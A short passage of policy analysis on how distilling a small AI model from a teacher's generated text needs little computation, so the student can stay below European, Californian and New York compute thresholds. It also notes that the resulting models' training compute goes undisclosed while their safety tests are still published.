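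Training a student on its teacher's text can transfer ability with little computation. If this teacher wrote about 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for its R1 students, generating them would add only 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the student's own training. Even counting every token of the teacher's reasoning, the student would stay below the European and Californian thresholds and New York's $5 million threshold.

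Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the training computation for Haiku 5.5, Luna or Gemini 3.5 Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether these models fall above or below these thresholds. The three companies publish safety tests for them anyway. A developer whose small model fell below the thresholds could stop publishing such tests without breaking California's frontier rules.
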